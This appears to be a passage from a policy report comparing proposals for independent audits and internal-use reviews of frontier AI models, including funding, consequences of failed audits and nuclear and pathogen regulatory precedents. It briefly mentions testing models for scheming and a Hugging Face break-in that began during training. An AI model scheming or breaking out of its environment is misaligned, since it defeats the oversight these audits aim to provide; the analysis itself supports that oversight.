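Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as a company's management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A training run, a serious incident or a major change to a model would trigger an extra review, and automated monitoring would cover things that change daily. Every favourable finding would list the conditions it depended on, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if any of them changed. This suits in-house models well, but there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count.

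Stix and colleagues would require a check before staff could use a highly capable model. A team of employees would test the model, above all for scheming (secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend). An independent board would read the results, decide whether to allow internal use and, if so, specify who could use the model and for what. The board could then conduct reviews of staff use as often as daily.

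Anthropic's one-day review of Mythos Preview came at about the right time by this standard, but the company judged the result itself. The proposal would have done less to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble began during training, before the check would have happened.

Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, recommend that the US government evaluate more internal systems. In their essay on the hidden frontier, they suggest extending CAISI's voluntary tests to earlier stages of development, with stricter standards for more capable models. They would also require companies to tell the government about their most capable internal systems, their security plans and how they use those systems. CAISI would then know which models to ask for.

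### Who would pay and choose

Evaluators now depend on charitable funding and payments from AI companies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors' fees to be independent of their findings, but they don't think that is enough, because an auditor may still hope to be rehired. They cite auditors' failure to prevent the collapse of Enron, the American energy company, as a warning about audit firms that earn most of their income from a few large clients.

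Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to having the audited company pay, including payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry. An insurer would have a financial reason to want an accurate account of the risk. They do not choose among these options, and they require a payer other than the company only at the third level and above. The fourth level would also require several independently selected teams. Under Illinois's law, the company chooses and pays the auditor.

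Under Stix and colleagues' plan, the company would appoint the independent board and presumably pay for it. They note that an outside board's power depends on its legal authority, since others may be able to overrule or dissolve it. They therefore also consider a board of government officials for models that affect national security. Acharya and Delaney's plan avoids the problem of a company choosing its own tester by having a public agency do the testing.

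### What would happen after a bad finding

Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor recommend repairs and that the company be able to correct factual errors before the report becomes final. The company's board, senior managers and sometimes regulators would get the full report. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion. This would be a marked improvement on METR's pilot, which a company could leave quietly.

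An audit would not itself force the company to stop using a model. The pressure would come mainly from customers, investors and insurers, or from governments that bought only audited systems. Brundage and colleagues recognise that this pressure is weak for a company that does not prioritise selling its models, such as Safe Superintelligence. It is also weak for an in-house model at a company whose public products have passed their audits. Brundage and colleagues discuss compulsory audits as one solution but do not settle on a particular law.

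In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would adopt the main state laws, including Illinois's, and then override them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Such a law could extend compulsory audits to the whole country, but could also prevent states from later adopting stricter ones.

A bad finding would have more immediate consequences under Stix and colleagues' proposal, because the board could refuse to let staff use the model, limit access to a few people or require closer monitoring. For the most serious dangers, a government agency might be able to veto a company's decision, and companies and governments would prepare emergency plans together. All this would be voluntary for companies at first, but Stix and colleagues hope that governments could make it attractive by offering cooperative developers help with security and electricity supplies. Delaney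 and Acharya call for stronger safeguards as models become more capable, but do not explain what should happen if a model fails a CAISI test.

### The comparison with nuclear power

Several of these proposals borrow from nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site. Stix and colleagues suggest that similar inspectors could review an AI company's records of internal use. Inspectors could do this without waiting for a launch or an invitation for each new model. At OpenAI, they might have connected the warning signs that different teams saw before the Hugging Face break-in.

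The comparison with reactors fails for models themselves, because a reactor stays in one place known to the regulator, while a model is a set of files that a company can copy, retrain or connect to new tools within a day. Data centres are more like reactors because they are large, expensive and hard to hide, which is one reason for auditors to start with computing power.

Tlaie and Farrell point out that nuclear power also has recognised international guidelines and national regulators, while AI has no generally accepted standard for outside evaluations. Even an inspector at OpenAI who read every message the agents exchanged would have had no agreed rule for when to stop the test.

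Delaney and Acharya draw a different lesson from the nuclear industry. They argue that public anger after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 led to rules so strict that construction of new American plants stalled until 2013. They want standards for AI in place before an accident causes a similar backlash.

Other industries offer closer precedents for regulating a product before it goes on sale. An American manufacturer that wants to test a new chemical in a small market must first persuade the Environmental Protection Agency that the trial poses no unreasonable risk. It must also state the maximum quantity it will make and the maximum number of people it will expose, according to Stix and colleagues. OpenAI described access to its long-running model as limited, but never published the limit.

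The rules for dangerous pathogens apply earlier. A laboratory in the United States must register with the government before it can possess or use the Ebola virus, whether or not it plans to sell anything. It must also submit plans for security, biological safety and emergencies. A similar rule for AI would cover an unreleased model from the moment it existed. But the government can list dangerous viruses by name, while a company may discover that a model is dangerous only after training and using it.
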